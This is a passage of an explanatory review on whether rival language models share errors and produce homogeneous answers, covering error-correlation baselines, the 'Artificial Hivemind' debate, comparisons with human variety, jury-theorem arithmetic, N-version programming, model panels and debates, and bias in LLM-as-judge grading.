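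The events were already over, so the models might have learned some outcomes in training. The study flagged the 154 questions (27.1%) on which all three models were correct and extremely confident. Without these questions, the average correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the full set. This check would miss an outcome that only one or two of the models had learned, or one that a model had learned but predicted with less confidence.

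The larger problem is how the study measured error. Both models' errors are calculated from the same outcome, so they will be correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two people each choose their forecasts at random from 0 to 100%, and half the events happen. Both forecasts will be too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't, so their errors will have a correlation of 0.75, about the same as the models' errors.

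The study compares its result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters from earlier research. A fairer comparison would use individual people's forecasts of the same 568 events. It would also help to calculate the correlation between the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't, which removes the effect of the shared outcome.

The study's better evidence of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 percentage points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini. Averaging their forecasts would not remove this bias. The models were also much less accurate than the website's human forecasters as a group. But the correlations alone do not show that the three companies' models make unusually similar errors, because the baseline for this measure is far from zero.

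### Allowing for hard questions

Jo, Garg and Raghavan make a similar objection to the leaderboard studies. They argue that Kim's and Goel's baselines allow for some models being better than others but treat all questions as equally hard. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study of 349 models, whose baseline he and his colleagues criticize here.

They built a richer baseline with item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. In their version, the probability that a model gets an item right is

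Φ(aθ + d)

where θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier items, and a shows how strongly success on the item depends on ability. The function Φ, from the bell curve, turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If θ and a are both 1, a model has an 84% chance on an item with d = 0 and a 16% chance on an item with d = −2.

The method then compares these probabilities with the actual results. Suppose a model had an 84% chance of getting an item right but got it wrong. Its residual, the result minus the prediction, is 0 − 0.84 = −0.84. If it had only a 16% chance, the residual for a wrong answer is −0.16, which is smaller because failure was expected. If two models' residuals are positively correlated across many items, the models succeed and fail on the same items more often than their abilities and the items' difficulty predict.

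Jo and colleagues applied this to slightly different versions of the Helm and Hugging Face data, with 72 and 451 models respectively. They compared four baselines: Kim's, Goel's, a version of item response theory that treats every item as equally hard, and the full version. Most models appeared strongly correlated under the first three baselines, but the correlations were much smaller under the full version, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

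The full baseline can also make agreement on a particular wrong answer look unsurprising. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, which turned Helm's 14,042 questions into 56,168 items. A model is scored as correct on a wrong option if it doesn't choose it. If most models choose the same wrong option, the method can therefore record that option as hard to reject and expect them to choose it. Jo and colleagues found similar results when they treated each whole question as one item.

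This result could be consistent with Goel and colleagues' conclusion that difficulty was not a significant cause of their trend, because the two groups tested different things. Goel and colleagues checked whether models were more alike on harder questions and found only a small difference. Jo and colleagues estimated each item's difficulty and measured how much agreement remained after accounting for it. Difficulty could explain much of the overall agreement without explaining why agreement rises with accuracy. Settling this would require repeating Goel and colleagues' comparison with the richer baseline.

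Changing the baseline can make models look more alike. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* found that four models' errors were more similar after adjusting for how common each feature of a writing system was than their raw error rates were. After the adjustment, the models' tendencies to attribute features to scripts that lack them had an average rank correlation of 0.91.

### When all the models are alike

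The richer baseline has its own weakness, which Jo and colleagues demonstrated in a second experiment. They began with only OpenAI's models from Helm, which probably share much of their training and design, and the method found almost no excess correlation among them. As they added other companies' models to the analysis, the estimated correlation among the OpenAI models rose, although those models' answers had not changed.

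Because the method estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own results, it can miss shared errors when the models are all similar. If the data include only OpenAI models and all of them fail a question, the method rates the question as very hard. If the data also include other companies' models that answer correctly, difficulty no longer explains the failure, and the OpenAI models' shared error becomes visible.

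Jo and colleagues confirmed this with simpler programs whose design they controlled. They trained 57 programs to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the rest used one of two other methods. The random forests seemed uncorrelated when analysed alone. Their similarity appeared when Jo and colleagues added the other programs and then 25 artificial ones whose successes were random.

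Given the two experiments, Helm's models may be either nearly independent once we allow for difficulty, or so alike that we cannot detect their shared faults from the data. Adding more models from companies that use the same data and methods might not help us tell which is true, because the comparison requires models that succeed where the others fail.

### Can a baseline explain everything?

Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of answers look independent. They assign every question a hidden type that specifies exactly which models will get it right. With three models there are eight types, from all right to all wrong. Once the type is known, one model's result adds no information about another's, so no unexplained correlation remains.

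Such a baseline describes the overlap perfectly but does not explain what causes it. Less extreme baselines can have the same fault. Jo and colleagues gave each model several abilities instead of one, and as they increased the number to 64, the unexplained correlations in both leaderboards shrank towards zero. One of those abilities might be skill at mathematics, which seems fair to allow for. Another might separate models trained on the same data from the rest, and allowing for that would remove the similarity the researcher hoped to measure.

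A researcher therefore has to decide what the baseline should account for. Jo and colleagues recommend basing this decision on a theory of how models behave rather than on which baseline fits the data best. They also recommend choosing varied models and questions. If reasonable baselines give different results, the researcher should look for a pattern in the data that explains why.

Jo and colleagues tried this on both leaderboards by describing each model with two ability scores. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters, which matched their origins, such as developer and model family, more closely than their overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. The researchers concluded that these models share some errors for reasons other than question difficulty. On HELM, almost all the variation followed a single scale of overall accuracy, and they could not tell whether the models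 were independent or just too similar for the method to work.

The Hugging Face result is the best evidence that some excess correlation remains even against a demanding baseline. But many of those models descend from the same few released models, so we would expect their origins to affect their errors. The Helm result is uncertain, but it is more relevant to competition between companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

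### Shared failures and shared causes

For someone who depends on several models, like the bank with three fraud detectors, the number of joint failures matters regardless of the baseline. Subject to the doubts about grading, Chen's 12.7% is a concern for such users because no method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed when every answer is wrong.

Raw agreement rates can't show that developers caused the overlap in errors, because they don't account for hard questions or tempting wrong answers. To show a cause, a study would have to find that models with a known ingredient in common, such as the same training data, make more of the same errors than equally accurate models that don't share it, on questions that human experts find equally hard. Without such evidence, a developer can't tell whether more varied training would help. It may achieve little if the questions are too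 hard for all current models.

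## Do models agree on questions with no single right answer?

Requests for a metaphor or a business idea have many acceptable answers, so researchers can't count shared errors on them. They instead measure output homogeneity, which is how similar different models' answers are. Rival companies' models generally give a narrower range of answers than people do. It is hard to tell how much narrower, because the most common measure gives a high similarity score to any two answers on the same topic.

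### How to compare answers without an answer key

The usual method relies on text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program assigns to a text, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Researchers compare two lists, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σ uᵢ² × √Σ vᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

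Suppose a town council asks two models how to reduce traffic. One answer is to charge drivers to enter the centre at rush hour, and the other is to make the buses free at rush hour. Imagine an embedding with three numbers, for how much a text concerns town traffic, road charges and free buses. The first answer gets (2, 1, 0) and the second gets (2, 0, 1). Their similarity is 4 / (√5 × √5) = 0.8, even though the policies are quite different. The score is high because both answers are about town traffic, which was the topic of the council's question. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and a single number rarely has such a clear meaning, but two different recommendations can still get a high score because they share a topic.

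In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a pair of answers with an embedding similarity of 0.852 that people rated only 2 out of 5 for overall similarity. They had eight people rate 90 pairs. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of how similar the answers were in meaning, while a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence reached 0.61. Embedding similarity barely predicted whether people would find two answers similar in form, such as length and layout.

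Researchers can also use a clustering program to sort the embeddings into groups, but the number of groups depends on the program and its settings. A more direct method is to read each answer, write down its main idea and count the ideas. A plain count can mislead if one idea dominates, so some studies calculate an effective number of ideas:

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of answers that contain idea i. Three equally common ideas give an effective number of 3. If one idea has 80% of the answers and two others have 10% each, the effective number is only 1.9.

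### The Artificial Hivemind

*Artificial Hivemind* makes the best-known case that rival models converge on open questions. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and named the collection Infinity-Chat. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests and reported detailed results for 25 models, with 50 answers from each model to each request.

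The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some models used the same phrases. When asked to describe a collection of slim iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Individual models also gave similar answers when they received the same request repeatedly, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

The most striking example was a request for a metaphor about time. The researchers plotted the 25 models' 1,250 answers on a two-dimensional map of their embeddings and saw two clusters, a larger one based on "time is a river" and a smaller one based on "time is a weaver". If that description is right, a writer who consulted all 25 models would get little more than two ideas.

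### Were there really two clusters?

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged that description in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They asked 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for metaphors about time and 11 other topics, collecting 50 answers per model on each topic. The original team also gave the researchers 2,150 time metaphors from 43 open models. The paper offers five lines of evidence against the two clusters.

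First, when they drew the same kind of map for their own answers, they saw about six groups for time and more than two for every other topic. Second, the two dimensions of these maps captured only 25% to 41% of the variation between answers, and it took at least 60 dimensions to capture 90%.

For the third, they ran three clustering programs on the full embeddings. On the original team's metaphors, one program found 42 or 44 clusters, depending on how much of each embedding it used, while the other two found 5 and 4. None found two, but the counts vary so widely that the exact number probably means little.

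For the fourth line of evidence, Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model, Claude Fable 5, instead of embeddings. It read each metaphor and recorded what time was compared to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the original team's. Weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the original team's answers, fewer than the 4.5% that compared time to a thief. The remaining answers contained many rarer comparisons.

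Time was an unusual choice of topic because it produced the least variety of the 12 topics within individual models, and the third least when the researchers pooled all the models' answers.

This evidence refutes the claim of two clusters, but the fourth line is not reassuring, because nine in ten answers used the same metaphor, which is more uniform than two clusters of equal size would be. The effective number of comparisons in the new answers was 6.2, partly because some answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that used only one metaphor, it was 1.9. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated and dispute only how that concentration is described. The fifth line is stronger evidence against the general claim, because it suggests that models vary more on most other topics.

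### A baseline that was too easy to beat

The same critics also object to the baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same request with answers to different requests, which typically have a similarity of only about 0.11. A similarity of 0.8 looks remarkable next to that because answers to different requests can have no topic in common, such as an answer about an invented religion and one about oxygen in the air. Two people who gave sensible answers to the same question would also exceed this baseline.

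Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter baseline, the similarity between pairs of answers that give different ideas for the same request. The median similarity was 0.72 when they identified these pairs by clustering the embeddings, and 0.70 when they had a language model label each answer's main idea. The table compares these pairs with the original study's figures for a sampling method meant to increase variety.

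| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, answers from one model | 81% | 61% |
| Different clusters | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, as labelled by a model | 54% | 20% |

A river metaphor and a thief metaphor can therefore pass the 0.8 threshold for convergence. The original pairs still pass it two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some excess similarity remains under the stricter baseline.

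The remaining excess is weak evidence about rival companies, however, because the original percentages compare a model's answers with its own. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The lowest average is about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas, and the highest is only about 0.1 above that. But their baseline could be too high because it comes from models' answers. If all the models write in a similar style, that style raises the baseline and hides some of the convergence.

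The original study also measured similarity between models by taking the 50 most similar answers to each request and counting how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about 8. The count would be 1 if every model's answers were entirely distinctive, and about 22 if the answers gave no indication of which model wrote them. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 varied human writers.

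Researchers also can't tell whether the river metaphor shows a fault in the models without human answers to the same requests. People have compared time to a river since antiquity and might use the metaphor as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but leave open whether one exists.

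The *Artificial Hivemind* team doesn't appear to have published a separate reply, but it seems to have revised its paper. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the paper as saying that the metaphors "form just two primary clusters". Another version describes "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection" and says that its random pairs are not a matched baseline. That version still reports a pronounced hivemind effect.

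### Comparisons with people

Other researchers have compared models with people directly. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different companies. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compared answers from 23 open models with volunteers' answers to the same requests in 13 languages. Parikh compared the one-word answers of 105 models with an earlier survey in which people listed members of 20 of the same categories.

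| Test | Figure | Different models | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for an object (Wenger and Kenett) | Similarity | 0.541 | 0.262 |
| A chain of associated words (Wenger and Kenett) | Similarity | 0.466 | 0.165 |
| Ten unrelated words (Wenger and Kenett) | Similarity | 0.335 | 0.181 |
| Open requests in 13 languages (Davey and colleagues) | Similarity | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| One member of a category (Parikh) | Share giving the most common answer | 69% | 36% |

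Models' responses were more alike than people's in every row. The similarity scores come from different embedding programs and kinds of text, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

In Wenger and Kenett's study, the models' individual answers were about as original as people's, so a user who saw only one model's answer would have no reason to suspect that other models gave similar ones. Answers from five versions of Meta's Llama were hardly more alike than those from the seven models from different companies. To check whether the models' longer answers were inflating the similarity, the researchers reworded the request and compared only one-word uses. Models were still more alike than people, but the gap was half as large (0.14 instead of 0.28), which suggests that the form of the answers explained some of the original difference. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

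In the multilingual study, the average similarity was 0.857 between one model's answers and 0.657 between different people's. The comparison is uneven because the researchers sampled each model 50 times, whereas each request had only about three human answers, all by different authors. A person who answered the same question 50 times would probably repeat themselves too. The small number of human answers makes the human average less precise but doesn't bias it. Comparing one model with several people is still useful for judging how varied the answers people receive are, because many users who might once have asked different friends now consult the same model.

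The 0.750 similarity between different models is the better measure of whether rival models are alike. Using it reduces the gap with people from 0.200 to 0.093. The models' answers were about four times as long as people's, but the gap for single models remained when Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters. It also remained when they switched embedding programs. They did not report either check for the comparison between different models.

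That comparison found models more alike than people in all 13 languages except Basque. Some of the smallest models wrote incoherent text in languages other than English, which made their answers look varied. For single models, the gap with people was generally larger when the model translated into the language better, so better models may not bring more variety.

Parikh compared one-word answers, which can be matched directly without embeddings. Models almost always named oak as their tree, but only 31% of people named it first. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. Parikh also gave each model one vote in each of 14 categories, so that repeated answers would not distort the result. With this weighting, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the people.

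The human answers came from American undergraduates around 2004, who were listing as many examples as they could, so the two groups did slightly different tasks. People were also more uniform than models in two of the 20 categories. The difference was tiny for occupations (33% compared with 32%), but for countries, 66% of people named the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others. Still, this is the clearest evidence that models choose from a narrower range than people do, although naming a tree is very different from giving advice.

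### Can users ask for more variety?

According to the passages that Schaeffer and colleagues quote from the original study, lasting variety requires changes to how developers train models. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that the study had tested only one alternative, a different sampling method, and they tried rewording the request. When they told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But they could classify fewer answers, and the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly.

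Wenger and Kenett promised their models $200 for the most creative answers. The average similarity between different models' answers fell from 0.54 to 0.42, still well above the 0.26 for people. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly reports that some prompts made individual ideas rarer, but different models' ideas stayed close together and relied heavily on digital technology.

People who ask models for something unusual may also all get the same thing. When Parikh asked 44 models for any fruit, they named 4 kinds. When asked for an unusual fruit, they named 12, but 44% of the answers were durian. Models also tend to share a second choice. When a model is asked for a condiment and doesn't answer ketchup, it answers mustard 91% of the time. Users can get more variety from one model by asking for it, but they can't count on two models to respond to that request differently.

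### Are models becoming more alike?

The answer depends on the measure. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings to compare three years of releases and found that variety had declined. Qiu and colleagues also found a decline using embeddings. They compared 15 open models, one from each of five families in each year from 2024 to 2026, and found that the average distance between different models' answers fell by 10%.

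They also applied 24 other measures, and most of those that changed significantly showed rival models becoming less similar. The distance between models rose by 9.6% when their answers were matched sentence by sentence. Sentence matching agreed with people's judgements of meaning better than embeddings did, so the embedding result alone is weak evidence of growing similarity. Individual models, by contrast, became more repetitive on most measures. The models were fairly small, and the newer ones sometimes differed in size and design from the ones they replaced, so the trend may not apply to the leading closed models.

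In Parikh's panel, successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave increasingly conventional one-word answers, but some of Anthropic's recent releases reversed that trend. Claude Fable 5, for example, chose gouda all eight times it was asked for a cheese, while most models chose a more common one. When Parikh compared models of similar size, there was no clear trend across the industry.

### Agreement on style, facts and values

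Two answers can share a style, a claim of fact or a value judgement, and most similarity scores mix all three. Similar style is usually the least serious, since it mainly makes writing dull. Differences in style can do more harm if they hide similar content. Qiu and colleagues scored each measure by

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

where D_between is the average distance between two models' answers to the same request, D_within is the distance between one model's answers, and D_random is the distance between randomly chosen answers. N is 1 if another model's answer differs no more than a second answer from the same model would. It was 0.905 for embeddings but 0.341 for one measure of shared wording, and only 0.115 for how answers began. A user who consults two models may therefore read two different-looking texts and believe that they have two independent opinions.

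The 0.905 figure exaggerates how similar the content is, because most of the random pairs answer different requests. Schaeffer and colleagues criticised this same weak baseline. In the underlying data, answers from different models were 74% further apart than answers from the same model (0.176 compared with 0.101).

Open questions often also involve facts. Suppose someone asks two models whether to open a restaurant, and both answers include the warning that nine in ten fail within a year. If the figure is wrong, the second answer repeats the error instead of correcting it, as also happens on tests with answer keys. Parikh cites a study by Wright and colleagues in which all 27 models produced less varied knowledge than a web search, so people who use a chatbot instead of searching may see fewer competing claims.

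Agreement on values can't be checked against a right answer, because reasonable people can disagree even when they know the same facts. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel and colleagues asked 26 models from six companies to judge what was legally reasonable in 25 situations. They put the same questions to about half of a group of 500 people and asked the rest what would be ideal. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers but usually clustered more tightly. For example, nearly all the models said a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a home.

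The models also tended to favour governments and companies, as these median answers show.

| What is reasonable? | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government may detain an immigrant before deportation | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a defendant may wait for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Share of profits a car maker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Months an employer may stop a former employee from joining a competitor | 6 | 12 |

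Some of these answers may reflect knowledge of the law more than a value judgment. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, and a model may be repeating that number. Researchers could tell the two apart by stating the existing rule in the question and asking whether it is reasonable. The models were also not unanimous, and on detention their answers varied more than people's did.

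Across all the questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, older people and people with degrees. If many people rely on models for such judgements, those groups' views could gain influence without anyone choosing this. Switching to another company's models would not help much, because the pattern appeared in every family of models.

Other evidence on values is mixed. Parikh cites a finding by Santurkar and colleagues that models' opinions cluster around those of one part of the population. Parikh also cites a Center for AI Safety project in which models produced nearly identical rankings when forced to choose between options. But Wenger and Kenett describe a test of ten models from four families that found little evidence of shared biases. Models may agree on broad rankings and still differ on particular groups or issues, so a result for one kind of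 question may not hold for others.

Shared values could also narrow what models learn to prefer. *Artificial Hivemind* collected ratings from 25 people for each answer in a large set, and found that automatic graders matched the average rating less well when people disagreed. A developer who trains a model with such a grader may teach it one group's taste on questions where tastes differ.

A model's refusals reflect its developer's values, and both agreement and disagreement between models about what to refuse can cause harm. If every leading model refuses the same legitimate request, users can't get help by switching companies, as Hugging Face found with American models. If models differ on a dangerous request, someone can take it to the most permissive one. A useful comparison between companies would report agreement on legitimate and harmful requests separately, because a single rate would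 combine the two problems.

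## When is agreement between models evidence?

Agreement between two models is evidence for an answer only if the models would probably have disagreed had the answer been wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, models A and B gave the same answer 794 times, and 740 of those shared answers were right, so 6.8% were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent and their wrong choices random, 1.4% would have been wrong. Shared answers were still more reliable than either model's answers alone, since A was wrong on 20% of the questions and B on 15%, but agreement helped much less than it would have if the errors had been independent.

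A user may consult a second model to check an answer, such as a tax calculation. A developer may use one to grade a rival's model, a practice called LLM-as-judge, instead of paying people to read thousands of answers. Developers also use one model to supervise another, for example by having it write the labels that the other learns from. Goel and colleagues call this grading and labelling "AI oversight", and expect people to depend on it more as models' mistakes become harder for humans to find. Gorbett and colleagues point out that none of these checks gives a warning when the two models agree, even if both are wrong.

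### The jury theorem

The classic argument for asking many people comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters, n, choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability p of being right, p is more than one half, and the votes are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

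where the sum runs over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Condorcet's jury theorem states that P rises with n and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority worse, and nine of them are right just 27% of the time.

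*Bridging Dependence* (2026) warns that correlated errors can reduce or even reverse the majority's advantage. Errors are independent when learning that one voter was wrong wouldn't help anyone guess whether another was. Two companies' models can answer separately and still fail this condition if both learned the same myth from the web.

### How many opinions is a panel worth?

A short derivation shows how much correlation reduces the value of a panel. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let v be the variance of one vote, which measures how much it varies from question to question, and let r be the correlation between any two votes. The variance of the average of n votes combines n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rv:

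[nv + n(n − 1)rv] / n² = (v/n)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The average of m independent votes has a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Five models with a correlation of 0.6 are therefore worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent ones. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so at this correlation any number of models is worth at most about 1.7 independent ones.

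| Correlation | 3 models | 5 models | 9 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The formula gives the variance of an average, which does not determine how often a majority is right. Suppose the bank's three fraud detectors each misclassify 10% of payments, and each pair has an error correlation of 0.4. The effective number is then 1.7, and any two detectors are both wrong on 4.6% of payments. The majority's error rate still depends on how often all three are wrong together. If all three are wrong whenever any two are, the majority is wrong on 4.6% of payments. If all three are never wrong together, each pair is wrong on a different 4.6%, and the majority is wrong on 13.8%, which is worse than using one detector.

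A majority vote can also have a limit that no number of extra models will overcome. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) assumes that each model's success depends partly on a hidden factor that affects them all. As the panel grows, the majority's error rate then approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

where e is each model's error rate, ρ is the correlation between the models' underlying scores (which differs from r, the correlation between their errors), and Φ is the bell-curve function used earlier. If e is 10% and ρ is 0.6, even an endless panel is wrong 4.9% of the time.

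### Programs written separately

Engineers relied on independent failures long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the programs give. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

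Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million simulated cases and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

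Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected from their individual failure rates if they were independent. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once. Four students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. The shared failures involved programs from both universities, so they did not come from one teacher or one group of friends. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

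Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students objected that the experiment used a casual development process, too little testing and too small a problem. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the Los Angeles experiments that reported failure rates, and that a participant with more than ten years' professional experience had made errors that coincided with a novice's. They could find no evidence that their critics had tested for independence. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991), co-authored by one of the critics, John Kelly, reports that a NASA-led team did test for independence, using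 20 programs, and also rejected it.

The criticism about scale is fair, since the longest program had about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the result might not extend to other problems. They also did not conclude that voting is useless. According to their reply, a single program failed on about 700 cases in a million on average, while a majority in a group of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, that second figure would have been about one. Voting made the system about 17 times more reliable, while independent failures would have made it several hundred times more reliable.

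That difference matters most for software whose failure can kill people. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates such software needs. The question is current again because, as *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes, language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program. Versions written by similar models may share more faults than the students' programs did.

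### Panels of models from different companies

Whether a panel of language models helps depends largely on what it replaces. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared a panel with its best member. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) made the same comparison with 15 models on legal questions. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared a panel with one model that answered repeatedly. A Qwen model wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and Liu either took the most frequent answer or had four models vote on the solutions, one each from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Moonshot.

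| Test | Mixed panel | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of sentences (Kohli) | 72.0% | Best member, 71.8% |
| Colombian law | 84.3% | Best member, 90.5% |
| Competition mathematics, 2024 (Liu) | 56.7% | One model, repeated, 36.7% |
| Olympiad mathematics (Liu) | 72.6% | One model, repeated, 65.4% |
| Graduate-level science (Liu) | 35.9% | One model, repeated, 33.3% |

The panels beat repeated answers from one model, but they barely beat their best member or did worse. Resampling a model tends to repeat its most common mistake, which a different model may not share. But several weaker models can outvote the best member when it is right. On the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so the vote often missed the correct answer. However, a user may not know in advance which member is best,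 and Kohli could identify it only by using the answer key.

Chen found that across 455 groups of three models, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on a harder test, and 2 points less accurate on an easier one. But when the models were about equally good, a mixed group of three beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points. Diversity therefore seems to help when it doesn't require adding much weaker models.

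The kind of question also matters. In the mathematics competition Liu used, each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so models that make different mistakes rarely arrive at the same wrong number. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer to a competition problem, but they did so on 3.0% of the science questions and 14.3% of the questions in a general test with up to ten options each. The improvement on the science questions was too small to be statistically significant. The 20-point gain in mathematics is promising, but it amounts to only six problems out of 30.

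Kohli's nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.39 and were together worth about 2.2 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from the panel raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Kohli estimated how much accuracy the panel had lost because the judges were not independent, and more elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of that loss.

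Some of the judges' apparent errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagreed about. But the nine models counted as only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each item, and these counted as between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the test. Because the draws were independent, ambiguous items alone explain why the ten human labels counted as fewer than ten votes. The models lost more votes than that, which suggests that they shared faults in addition to facing the same hard questions.

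Unanimity was still informative, since the nine judges were right 90.9% of the time when they all agreed, compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented. *HCP-MAD* (2026) similarly uses agreement between two different models to decide which questions are easy enough to skip further discussion. This can save money, but 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts in Kohli's test were wrong, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. A bank that skipped human review whenever its models agreed would miss such errors.

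### When models discuss their answers

Some developers let models read one another's answers and revise their own, hoping they will settle on the best-supported answer. Discussion can spread a correct answer, but it also makes later answers depend on earlier ones. Agreement after a debate is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement reached separately. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) found that when a debate about engineering questions stopped as soon as all the models agreed, 17.4% of the resulting answers were wrong. Some models had changed correct answers to match an incorrect consensus.

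Mixing models does not reliably prevent this. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), mixed teams did worse than the best team of identical models in six of eight comparisons. On hard arithmetic, a Qwen model debating with a Llama model scored 33.7%, while Qwen models debating each other scored 58.8%. The models were small, and each comparison used only 100 questions and one run. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reviews more favourable evidence, including a round-table experiment in which using different models produced the largest gain. Recording each model's answer before the discussion is a sensible precaution, because it lets users tell whether the models agreed independently or one persuaded the others.

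### Grading a rival's model

A judge that shares a model's mistakes will mark them as correct. Kim and colleagues showed this by using the answers of each company's most accurate model on the Helm leaderboard as the answer key for all the other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated models more accurate than itself.

The invented figures below show how this happens. The judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks another model's answer as right whenever it matches the judge's own.

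| | Judge's mark | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Right | 55 | 78 |
| Only the judge right | Wrong | 25 | 2 |
| Only the model right | Wrong | 5 | 12 |
| Both wrong, same answer | Right | 12 | 5 |
| Both wrong, different answers | Wrong | 3 | 3 |
| True score | | 60 | 90 |
| Judge's score | | 67 | 83 |

A model gains a mark for each wrong answer it shares with the judge and loses one for each right answer the judge rejects. The weaker model gains 12 marks and loses 5, so the judge overrates it by 7. The stronger model gains 5 and loses 12, so the judge underrates it by 7. A model from the judge's own company tends to share more of the judge's wrong answers and so gains more marks. If the errors were independent and the questions had four options, the judge would underrate the weaker model too, giving it about 51 instead of its true score of 60.

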